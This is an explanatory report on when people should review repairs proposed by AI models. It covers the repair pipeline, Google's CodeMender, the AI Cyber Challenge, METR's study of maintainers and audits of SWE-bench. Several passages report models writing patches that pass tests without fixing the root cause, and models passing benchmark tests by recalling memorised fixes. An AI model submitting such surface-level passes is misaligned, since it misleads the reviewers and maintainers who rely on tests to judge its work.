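# Human review of automated repairs: when a person should validate or refine changes proposed by a model

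## What is an automated repair, and where can a person step in?

An automated repair is a change that a program proposes to fix a known fault in an existing artefact, usually source code but sometimes a database record or a test question with the wrong answer in its key. Language models now write many such changes, and someone must decide whether to apply each one without review, have a person review it first, or drop it.

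For software, the research field is called automated program repair. Le Goues, Pradel and colleagues write in *Automated Programming and Program Repair*, the report of an October 2024 seminar, that the field originally aimed to spare developers some of the work of debugging human-written code. They add that people rarely write down formally what a program should do, so a repair tool has to infer it from documentation, earlier versions of the code or the way the program behaves when it runs.

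The field defines automated repair fairly narrowly. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes only systems that modify something (source code, a script, a configuration file) in response to a bug, a failing test or a security flaw. It excludes tools that only find faults and tools that write code from scratch.

### From fault report to deployment

In a hypothetical online shop, the checkout code spreads a voucher's value evenly over the items in the cart by dividing it by the number of items. When a customer presses the checkout button with an empty cart, the code divides by zero and the site crashes.

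The crash produces a fault report, here an entry in the error log with the line where the program stopped. Other reports come from a user's complaint, a failing test or a security scanner. The repair tool then has to locate the fault, which may not be on the logged line. The division fails there, but the mistake may be in the cart page, which let the customer continue with an empty cart. Experiments often skip this step. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) told each model which method (a named block of code) contained the bug, so that it could measure patch-writing by itself. Success rates from such a set-up probably overstate what the same models would achieve with only a crash log.

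Next the tool generates candidate repairs, proposed changes that nobody has yet accepted. For code the usual word is patch. The same researchers began with 200 patches per bug, noticed that the ones able to pass the tests mostly turned up among the first 30, and cut the number to 30. For the shop, suppose the tool writes three:

- Return zero as the discount per item whenever the cart is empty.
- Raise an error, which the checkout page catches and shows to the customer as a message that the cart is empty.
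- Change the cart page upstream, so that the checkout button stays inactive until the cart contains something.

Automatic checks then accept or reject each candidate without a person. These can be tests, a build, analysis tools or a second language model acting as judge. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) describes the classic arrangement, in which the tool receives a faulty program and a suite of tests, at least one of which reveals the fault, and looks for a patch that passes them all. The shop's old tests use full carts, and it adds one that presses the checkout button with an empty cart and fails if the site crashes. All three patches pass. A person now decides which of them to accept, if any, and the shop deploys the accepted patch to the live site.

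### What passing the tests leaves open

A repair is plausible when it passes the available automatic checks. It is correct when it removes the fault and does no harm, whether or not the checks can show it. The return-zero patch is plausible but incorrect. It stops the crash, so the checkout goes on to add the flat delivery fee and charge the customer for an empty parcel. No test covers this because, before the patch, no empty order got that far.

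*Smart Contract Repair* (2019), a paper on repairing blockchain programs, explains that tests describe only part of the intended behaviour, so a patch that passes all of them can still be wrong. Somebody has to examine such patches by hand to learn which ones are correct. Newer tools have the same problem. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026) found two frontier models adding guard code that passed the tests but didn't fix the root cause.

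Even examining patches by hand requires a standard. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* had two of its authors compare each plausible patch with the fix written by the software's own developers, and counted the patch as correct if the two were equivalent in meaning. This standard gives a firm answer, but if the shop's developers had fixed the crash with an error message, the inactive button would not count as correct, even though the shop's owner might have liked it better.

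The choice between the message and the button is an ambiguous repair, meaning that several changes could be right because nobody settled the intended behaviour. More testing cannot resolve it, since nobody can write the test without first making that decision. Someone who can speak for the shop has to make it.

Suppose the owner decides that no customer should reach the checkout with an empty cart. The standard for a correct repair is now clear, and the inactive button is the obvious candidate. It may still be wrong, because a customer could open the checkout from a bookmark or empty the cart in a second browser tab. The repair is therefore uncertain, meaning that the standard is clear but it is in doubt whether the repair meets it. More evidence helps here, and one extra test that opens the checkout from a bookmark would remove much of the doubt. The person who thinks of that test needs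 to know the code but needs no particular authority over the product.

A reviewer who spots the bookmark problem can either validate or refine the repair. Validating means accepting or rejecting the patch as it stands, so the reviewer could simply reject it. Refining means editing the code, or describing the gap to the model and having it write a new version that also blocks empty carts at the checkout page. Refining takes more effort, but it saves a patch that was nearly right.

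### Where a person can enter

Judging a finished patch is the most familiar job for a person, but the pipeline has other openings. Yang and colleagues treat human feedback as an input that any repair system can draw on, alongside test results and program analysis, and they do not tie it to the last stage. A person can enter at five points:

- Choosing which faults to attempt. The shop's team might hand the empty-cart crash to the tool and keep anything that touches card payments for itself.
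- Settling the intended behaviour. The owner says what should happen when the cart is empty, before or after seeing the candidates. This is the only entry that resolves an ambiguous repair.
- Approving a plan. Before the tool writes code, a developer reads a short description of the change (deactivate the button, leave the voucher calculation alone) and can redirect it while nothing has yet gone into the patch.
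- Judging the patch. A reviewer reads the finished change together with the results of the checks, and validates or refines it.
- Auditing a sample after deployment. The team lets some patches go live unseen and later reads, say, one in twenty. Customers may meet a mistake before the auditor does, but the team learns how often the tool goes wrong.

A person who steps in earlier has less to read but has to imagine more of the result. An owner can settle the empty-cart question in a sentence and still not think of bookmarks until a patch exists. A reviewer at the patch stage has real code to look at, possibly a lot of it. Some tools deliberately produce more patches for review. ChatRepair, a system built on ChatGPT, takes the first plausible patch it finds and asks the model for variations on it. *Keep the Conversation Going* (2023) argues that a longer list of patches is more likely to contain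 a correct one, which developers must then find by inspecting the list. Whether that reading is worth the time depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

### From search to agents

The early tools worked by search. GenProg, among the best known, made random changes to a program, favoured the variants that passed more tests and went on changing those. A 2012 paper on it reported fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each. Researchers at that time mostly scored such tools by counting patches that passed the tests, as *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) recounts. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar tools and judged the overwhelming majority incorrect.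 Industrial use started small. In *Fixing bugs in your sleep*, Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues (2017) described Janus Manager, a scheduling system for rehabilitation clients that fixed 22 of its own bugs in just over six months, working in the evening after the last user had logged out. Facebook followed in 2018 with SapFix, which it used on its Android app. As Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* explains, the tool could undo the change that had introduced a crash, apply a template drawn from engineers' past fixes, or try small mutations of the faulty statement. It tested the results and sent them to an engineer, who had to approve a fix before it could be deployed. According to *Genetic Improvement @ ICSE 2020* (2020), a workshop report, every system of this family then in use required a person to accept its changes.

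Language models first wrote the patches and later did much of the rest of the repair. In 2023, ChatRepair's developers reported that it had fixed 162 out of 337 bugs at $0.42 each. Participants in the 2024 seminar organised by Le Goues and colleagues heard about RepairAgent, which its developers presented as the first autonomous repair agent built on a language model. An agent chooses its own next step, so RepairAgent decided when to gather information about a bug, look for reusable code or test a fix. It repaired 164 bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of real faults, at about 14 cents each. Yang and colleagues have since sorted 66 language-model systems from January 2022 to April 2026 into four designs, depending on whether the repair relies mainly on retraining the model, on the prompt, on a workflow fixed in advance, or on the model's own choices as it runs. The last design matters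 most for human review because an agent stops to ask a person only where its designers have made it stop, while a fixed workflow has obvious places to do so. The 2024 seminar's panel on deployment still counted the choice between an autonomous agent and a human in the loop among the open questions.

### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws, is a current example of the whole pipeline. Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that over six months it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code. It locates faults with a debugger, code search and program analysis. In one case, the crash report showed a program overrunning a block of memory, but the cause lay elsewhere, in how the program tracked XML elements as it read a file.

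Besides a test suite, CodeMender's automatic checks include fuzzing (running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find failures) and comparisons between the old and new versions. A language model also checks whether the changed code still does the same job, and if it finds a difference, the agent revises the patch. Only patches that passed all these checks reached a person. In October 2025, Google's researchers reviewed every one of them before submitting it upstream, to the project that owns the code.

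In 2026 Google took CodeMender in two directions, and whether that rule survived differs between them. On 21 July it opened the tool to business customers in a public preview (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*), and the tool was still in preview in early November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*). In this version the customer's own developers, rather than Google's staff, review and approve each patch before committing it to their code. Google's staff could not do this because its engineers have no access to customers' code, according to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*.

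The customer can step in at several of the points above. It can import its own list of vulnerabilities instead of having CodeMender search for them, and it can supply context at every stage, such as a coding rule the patch must follow. The overview includes no separate step for approving a plan or for auditing patches after deployment. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) listed audit logs among the features Google still planned to add.

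Review is stricter at some points in the repair process than at others. Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* describes what happens when a developer asks CodeMender for a fix. CodeMender writes a candidate patch, applies it to a copy of the code in an isolated environment, builds the program, runs its tests, and then repeats the attack that had proved the flaw real. By default, it also asks the developer to confirm each change before writing it to a file. Either a command-line option or a line in the settings can turn off these confirmations, and the patch then reaches the developer's working copy without anyone having looked at it.

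A person can step in a second time at the commit, which makes the change part of the project's recorded code. In *Protect codebases at machine speed*, Google Cloud promises that CodeMender will not commit anything by itself and that a developer will review every patch by hand first. The same page also describes a version that runs unattended inside automated pipelines. The promise is credible as a description of what the tool does, but the customer decides whether a developer actually reads the patch before the commit, and a team in a hurry could presumably script that step as well. Pogorelec reported that in November Google added human checks on local file writes and on the commands that the agent runs. These checks tighten control over the agent while it works, but they do not ensure that a developer reads the patch.

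CodeMender patches also reach projects through OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service that fuzzes open-source software to find bugs. Since 29 July 2026, when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, it can attach a CodeMender patch to its report. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), the service withholds patches from projects that restrict AI-written code, and any project can opt out. Google's engineers still review the proposed patches personally, as they did in October 2025, but Kilian and Ingram call this review "a temporary measure during this beta phase". If Google ends it, the first person to read a patch will be the project's maintainer, who has the authority to accept it and will have only the automatic checks to rely on.

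## What do reviewers find in repairs that pass every automatic check?

In two studies published in 2026, one on security flaws and one on ordinary bugs, experts rejected a large share of the patches that had passed every test. Not every rejected patch had a real fault, though, and some working patches fail tests.

### Security patches in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 as a contest for systems that find and patch security flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on open-source projects such as curl and Wireshark. The scored projects contained 63 known vulnerabilities. The organisers based most of these on historical flaws but wrote them new for the contest, so that they would not be in the models' training data.

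In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest and ran their own experiment to see which of the 63 vulnerabilities an ordinary coding agent could patch in ideal conditions. They tested two agents: Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a component of the winning team's system that does little more than search the code and write a patch. For every vulnerability, each agent received an input that triggers the flaw, the resulting error report and a trace of the function calls that led to the crash. Each agent had three runs per vulnerability, with up to three patches per run. Automatic validation built the program, replayed the attack and ran the project's functional tests. Two security experts then examined the patches that passed.

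The experts found semantic faults, where the code ran but did the wrong thing, in 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (37.7%) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (45.6%). These counts probably refer to vulnerabilities rather than individual patches, because the remaining 33 and 31 match the number of vulnerabilities each agent patched correctly. If so, an agent that produced several wrong patches and one correct one for the same vulnerability counts as successful, and the figures may understate how often an individual passing patch was wrong. Checking by hand took about a person-week per agent, or roughly 45 minutes per case. The model calls cost $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval.

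The better systems in the contest itself made fewer mistakes. Team Atlanta, the winner, got 31 of its 37 patches right (83.8%), and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, got 19 of 24 right (79.2%). With so few patches, either team's true error rate could plausibly be under 10% or over 30%. Two other teams got fewer than a third of their patches right, but Zhang and colleagues trace this mostly to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, probably because the systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly.

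The contest and the experiment also used different measures of success. The contest organisers scored each patch against the attack inputs that all seven teams had found, whereas experts judged the two baseline agents' patches by reading the code. The contest patches may therefore have had faults that the scoring missed.

### Five kinds of wrong patch

Zhang and colleagues sort the baseline agents' mistakes into five kinds. They give examples of each but no totals, and some examples belong to several kinds.

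A patch can address the wrong root cause, removing the symptom but leaving the defect, as the return-zero discount did in the online shop. Several vulnerabilities in PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files, sent the program into an infinite loop, and a common patch was a hard-coded limit on the number of iterations. The attack no longer hangs the program, so the replay passes. But the mistake that kept the loop from ending is still there, and a long, legitimate document might now hit the limit. Agents were prone to this kind of error when the crash occurred far from its cause.

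An incomplete fix stops the reported crash but leaves the same weakness open elsewhere. Mongoose, a networking library, combines its source files into one large file, and directives in that file make error reports name the original files. The agents patched the files named in the report and missed the combined file. In PDFBox, a patch meant to stop malicious XML from loading external files left out a critical security setting. In other projects, agents corrected one call to a faulty memory function but not the function itself, so any other code that calls it remains exposed.

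Some patches remove the flaw but also change how the program behaves in normal use. Commons Compress, a Java library for handling archives, had a flaw that let a link inside an archive point outside the folder where the user was unpacking it. The patch rewrote relative links as absolute paths, when it only needed to check where each link led. The rewritten links would break if the user later moved the folder. In libavif, an image library, a patch mishandled the neighbouring pixels used to convert colours along the edges of pictures, so the colours there were wrong. The functional tests covered neither behaviour.

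A patch can also introduce a new bug. In shadowsocks, a proxy tool, an agent added a stray "break" statement that made part of the encoding logic unreachable. In systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux machines, an agent deleted a call that frees memory, causing a memory leak. Other patches for the same systemd flaw addressed the wrong root cause or were incomplete.

The last kind comes from missing domain knowledge. Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, handles packets that include their own length. An attacker can set that length to any number, so a program has to distinguish it from a length it has verified. The agents confused the two. Another Wireshark patch required knowing how the project manages the standard memory addresses that industrial cameras use to announce themselves on a network. An expert in C who had never worked with those cameras could easily make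 the same mistake or approve a patch that contained it.

### What maintainers would merge

The security experts judged whether a patch was correct. A maintainer also has to decide whether to accept it into the project, and may refuse working code because it is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often patches that pass the tests also meet maintainers' standards.

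METR took its patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and its patch counts as resolving the issue if it passes hidden tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, and paid them to review 296 AI pull requests covering 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to find out whether good patches were failing the tests. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from late 2025. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

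The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches from the same benchmark, all of which their projects had merged long before, and accepted only 68% of them. A rejection by itself is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

On that scale, the models scored 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

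The adjustment is reasonable but rough. It is exact if maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. If they accept some bad patches, the adjusted figures overstate the models' performance. If they accepted some of the old human patches because they recognised them, which METR considers possible, 68% is too high a standard and the adjusted figures understate the models' performance.

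METR also tested whether the maintainers were rejecting patches over minor details. It asked them to rate how close each patch was to being mergeable, and counted ratings of 80% or more as successes. About 85% of the human patches met this lower standard. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so minor flaws can't explain most of the gap.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. These reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. The accepted share barely rose with Claude 4 Opus, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality.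 GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR cautions that the agents in its study had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers had no live test or style-checking tools, because METR had to load each patch into an old version of the project, so they relied on METR's word that the patches had passed the tests. METR also told them to overlook missing tests and removed leftover debugging files beforehand, both of which favoured the models. No model in the study is newer than late 2025, so the share of passing patches that maintainers would refuse today could be quite different. It is also unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is growing. Maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly, but the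 difference was barely significant and largely disappeared when METR looked only at the best model of each period.

### Tests that reject good patches

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. Its sample of 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, seemed to justify this, since a valid patch had failed the tests for only one issue. A month earlier, an OpenAI audit of the same benchmark had found many more problems with the tests.

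OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. In 59.4% of the problems, the engineers found faults in the tests or the problem description serious enough to make the problem extremely hard or impossible to solve, for people as well as models.

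The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One issue asked for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to read the type annotations in that code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so a correct patch that uses a different name crashes the test file before any checks run. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description never mentioned. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The problem description given to the model covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

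The two results conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, which are probably more likely to have faulty tests, while METR's sample came from just three projects. A problem with an unfair test can also receive patches that are wrong for other reasons, which a maintainer would reject anyway. The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected. It amounts to at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%, even though three experts per problem had already tried to remove such faults.

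Some models pass the unfair tests anyway because their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce at least some of the benchmark's original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

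OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. For this benchmark, the auditors also looked for tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers picked this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the 4.1% that OpenAI's AI-assisted review had found. Weak tests are presumably harder for an automated audit to notice than unfair ones, because they don't produce the puzzling failures that unfair tests do.

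A correct patch can also fail because something goes wrong while the tests run. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) gives an easy way to measure this. Language models often reproduce the developer's own fix exactly, and such a copy has to pass, so any recorded failure is an error in the test set-up. Nafis examined an archive of 55,466 patches for bugs in Defects4J. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA, a model trained for repair, had produced exact copies, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Comparing the two models on these records would therefore wrongly count errors in the test set-up against GPT-4. Most of the other recorded failures were genuine. When Nafis re-ran a random sample of them, 147 of the 152 patches that produced a result failed again.

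### Grading for a maintainer's approval

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode to test whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR's experiments among the reasons for this approach. Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects, who spent over 40 hours on each task writing down what a patch must do before they would accept it.

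A program or a language model, rather than a maintainer, checks the models' patches against written criteria. Hidden tests check the behaviour. The agent must also write its own tests. The grader runs these on the unrepaired code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there would not detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the patch may touch and how many lines it may add, and a language model grades style against written instructions. To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, another model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the agent chose.

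Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a patch that misses one scores zero, however good the rest of it is. One task asked for a single function to print all of a C++ program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but, for warnings several lines long, used it only for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output, a flaw the maintainer had made a blocker. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's present behaviour could have found the flaw. But if a developer later redirects warnings to a log file, only the first line of each will go there.

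Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, made the tasks larger and added 43% more blocking criteria per task. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, meaning conditions that the task doesn't state but that an agent could infer from the code. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of a program and a sibling part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Fixing only the first is the kind of incomplete repair seen in the AI Cyber Challenge, and the benchmark now checks for it. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 49.1% in November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

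The best model's score of 49.1% means that at least that share of its patches cleared every blocker, but it doesn't measure how many maintainers would merge. The share that cleared every blocker is probably higher than the score, because those patches could earn less than full marks and the rest earned nothing. Up to about half of the model's attempts still had a problem that a maintainer would consider a reason to refuse the patch. Cognition chose difficult tasks, however, so the failure rate for everyday fixes should be lower.

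People also find the maintainers' standard hard to meet. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers found edge cases that the original had missed. In one case, an automated audit found a security hole in the merged code. These findings, along with METR's 68%, are a reason not to define a correct repair as one that a human wrote and a maintainer merged.

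### Weak models or weak tests?

The 37.7% for Claude Code is not the model's error rate, because it depends as much on the tests as on the model. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 50 are correct. If the tests catch 20 of the 50 wrong ones, 80 patches pass and 30 of those (37.5%) are wrong. If better tests catch 40 of the same agent's wrong patches, only 60 pass and 10 of those (about 17%) are wrong. Reviewers need to know the share of wrong patches among those that pass, but it can't be carried over to a project with different tests, and it can't be used to rank models unless they all faced the same tests.

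The kinds of mistakes are better evidence about the models, because even when a weak test lets a loop limit through, the model wrote that limit. Zhang and colleagues gave their two agents an input that reproduced each flaw, and the agents still often treated the crash site as the place to repair. This was a weakness in those agents at that time, and hardly a limit on automated repair in general. Systems in the contest solved 16 cases that both baseline agents failed, including flaws in Mongoose and systemd where the baselines' patches were incomplete. The experiment also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and current models are far stronger.

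METR's rejections for code quality are harder to interpret. A model that writes verbose code on its first attempt may write concise code once a maintainer asks for it, but the study didn't let models revise their work. The lack of feedback is a weaker explanation for the rejections for failing to solve the problem, because the model was given the issue and its submission didn't resolve it. FrontierCode gives its agents the project's written guidelines along with the task, yet the best models still miss many of the requirements. That looks more like a real weakness in working out what a project's maintainers want.

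The unfair tests in OpenAI's audit barely measure a model's ability to repair code. A model can fail one because it chose a different function name, which isn't a mistake, or pass because it remembered the expected name.

### How many of these faults could a better check catch?

Nobody has directly counted how many of the wrong patches would still pass a stronger set of checks. Zhang and colleagues don't report re-running the patches against one, but their cases do indicate what kind of check would be needed for each kind of fault.

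| Kind of fault | A check that could catch it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong root cause | More attack inputs, plus unusually large but valid files | Somebody has to decide which large files are valid |
| Incomplete fix | Fuzzing the patched program; a search for the same pattern elsewhere | Fuzzing may not reach the remaining flaw in the time allowed |
| Altered behaviour | Running the old and new versions on the same ordinary inputs | It finds differences but can't tell which ones are acceptable |
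| New bug | Memory-leak detectors and warnings about unreachable code | Mistakes in the program's logic often trigger neither |
| Missing domain knowledge | Tests based on the protocol's specification | Whoever writes the tests needs the same knowledge |

Most of these checks already exist, some of them in CodeMender. In the contest, the more accurate systems tended to try several attack inputs against each patch, fuzz the patched program or have a model criticise the result. The Shellphish team fuzzed every patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were accepted. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the team's strict filtering and partly to which challenges it happened to patch. The sample is also small. A system that gets one patch in five wrong would still get 11 in a row right about one time in twelve.

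In the contest, the baseline agents were wrong in 38 to 46% of the cases that passed their checks, compared with 16 to 21% for the two leading systems. As a crude estimate, the leading systems' extra components may have removed around half of the errors. This probably overstates the effect of the checks, because the leading systems also used better agents to write the patches and faced a different standard of correctness. Nobody has tested the components one at a time. These results suggest that better automatic checks could remove a substantial part of the faults in security patches, possibly half, but would still leave too many to ignore.

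Whether an automatic check could have caught the problems in METR's patches depends on why the maintainers rejected them. A style checker would have caught some of the poor code. Projects commonly run one on every pull request, but the maintainers in the study didn't have one. FrontierCode shows that maintainers can turn even their taste in design into automatic criteria, but doing so took them more than 40 hours per task. That is reasonable for a benchmark that will grade many models, but far too long for a single bug. For an individual repair, writing much shorter criteria is more practical.

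*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 33 studies and found that additional tests expose faults that the original tests missed but can also reject valid alternative patches. This risk is greatest when a check treats the developer's fix as the right answer. In one of the studies, reviewers judged 177 patches correct, but the code in 45 of them differed from the developer's version, and some changed a different part of the program. Wu and colleagues add that a model-written test may rest on the same misreading of the issue as the patch, in which case the patch will pass.

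Passing tests never proves a patch correct, so some questions can't be settled by more testing. Nafis gives an example in which two repair tools, A and B, each patch the same three bugs. On the first bug, they offer the same patch. On the second, A's patch passes every test and B's fails, and on the third, B's passes and A's fails. Let *a* be 1 if A's passing patch on the second bug is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be the same for B's on the third. A's lead is then (*a* − *b*)/3. More tests can show that *a* or *b* is 0 but never that either is 1, so a tie always remains possible. Only evidence that a patch is correct, such as a person's review or a proof that it is equivalent to a known fix, can put one tool ahead. In practice, Nafis found that three rounds of testing took 34.7 hours of computing and left one comparison undecided, which a 0.8-hour re-run of the developer's fix then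 settled.

Similarly, if the extra checks find nothing in a single patch, it is more likely to be correct, but a reviewer still has to judge whether that is likely enough for this piece of code. If a check does find a difference, as a comparison of old and new behaviour would have done for the links in Commons Compress, the reviewer may still have to decide whether users would mind.

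## How well do people judge proposed repairs, and does their attention last?

Developers who receive a wrong patch that passes the tests usually fail to catch it. In the most careful experiment, 27 of 40 attempts that began with such a patch ended in a fix that was still wrong. Attention also seems to fade when people approve one thing after another, but the main evidence for that comes from people approving an agent's commands rather than reviewing repairs.

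### Developers with a ready-made patch

In two controlled experiments, researchers gave developers machine-generated patches and measured what the developers did with them. Both experiments used repair tools that predate current language models.

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 people (44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from a crowdsourcing site) to fix five real bugs in Java programs. For each bug, early repair tools had produced two patches that passed all the tests. Developers and students in a previous survey had ranked these patches by acceptability, so Tao and colleagues called the better-ranked patch of each pair high-quality and the other low-quality. Participants saw one of the two patches or, as a control, only the name of the faulty method.

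The control group's submitted fixes were correct 48% of the time, compared with 71% for participants given a high-quality patch and 33% for those given a low-quality one. The improvement is statistically significant, but the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Good patches helped most on the hardest bug, which 70% of the people who had one fixed and nobody else did. On the easiest bug, the control group, which had only the method's name, did best. The patches had little effect on time, which averaged 14.7 to 17.3 minutes across the three groups.

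"Low-quality" in that study could mean wrong, ugly or both. In *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024) separated correctness from other aspects of quality. They recruited 40 computer science students with a median of six years' programming experience and used nine real bugs from Defects4J. Each student spent about 30 minutes on each of four bugs, with different help each time: only the project's tests, the fix by the project's own developers, a correct patch from a repair tool, or a misleading patch from a repair tool. The misleading patches passed every test but didn't properly fix the bug. The researchers didn't tell the students where a patch came from or whether it was correct, but did warn them that passing all the tests doesn't necessarily mean the bug is fixed.

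| Help given | Correct fix | Wrong fix that passes the tests | Fix that fails the tests | No fix | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 24.9 |
| Misleading patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 23.5 |
| Correct tool patch | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19.6 |
| Developers' fix | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 16.6 |

(Nine attempts count in both of the last two rows, because for one bug the tool's patch was identical to the developers' fix.)

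A correct patch from a tool raised the success rate from 38% to 98%. Eladawy and colleagues report this benefit as 14,000%, a figure that compares odds in a statistical model. A misleading patch lowered the success rate from 38% to 20%, a decline just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wrong fixes that passed the tests rose from 6 to 27, an increase far too large to be due to chance. Misleading patches also saved no time.

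When participants had only the tests, 15 of 40 attempts ended without any fix, compared with three when they also had a misleading patch. Many attempts that would otherwise have left the bug open seem to have ended with a wrong fix that looked finished. A team is more likely to return to an open bug than to one it believes it has closed.

Whether a tool's patches help such developers overall depends on how many of the patches are correct. At these success rates, showing patches produces more correct fixes than showing none once a little over a fifth of the patches are correct, but it also produces more hidden wrong fixes unless nearly four fifths are correct. The two coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested on security flaws were right in 54 to 62% of the cases that passed the checks. With reviewers like these students, patches of that quality would have increased both correct fixes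 and hidden wrong ones.

The students often sensed that something was wrong. They rated the misleading patches 6.05 out of 10 for quality on average, compared with 8.75 for the correct tool patches, and one student described a misleading patch as "treating symptoms rather than disease". Many still submitted the misleading patches. When the researchers asked students to explain the bug, those given a misleading patch failed to show they understood it in 75% of cases, compared with 30% for those given a correct one. About three-quarters of the students who didn't understand the bug submitted the patch they had been shown, whether it was right or wrong.

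Programming experience made no measurable difference to any of this, but the participants were students, so the result is weak evidence about senior engineers. In the earlier experiment by Tao and colleagues, more experienced participants did better overall, but they too succeeded less often when given low-quality patches (45%) than when given only the method's name (60%).

A longer list of patches may not help either, although ChatRepair's developers argue for one. Eladawy and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Cambronero and colleagues gave participants five patches for a one-line bug. All five passed the tests, but only one was correct. The list made participants neither faster nor more accurate.

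### What may not carry over to today's models

A maintainer might well do better than these students, who had never seen the code before, worked alone and had half an hour. The students also had to produce a fix, so one who distrusted a patch still had to come up with something else, whereas a reviewer can reject it. Reviewers who know the code reject many patches. Facebook's engineers judged only 48% of SapFix's patches correct, according to Eladawy and colleagues, and edited half of those. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had once merged.

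Reviewers who are willing to reject patches may still reject the wrong ones. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, professional developers judged 189 patches, and all five reviewers of a patch agreed only 62% of the time.

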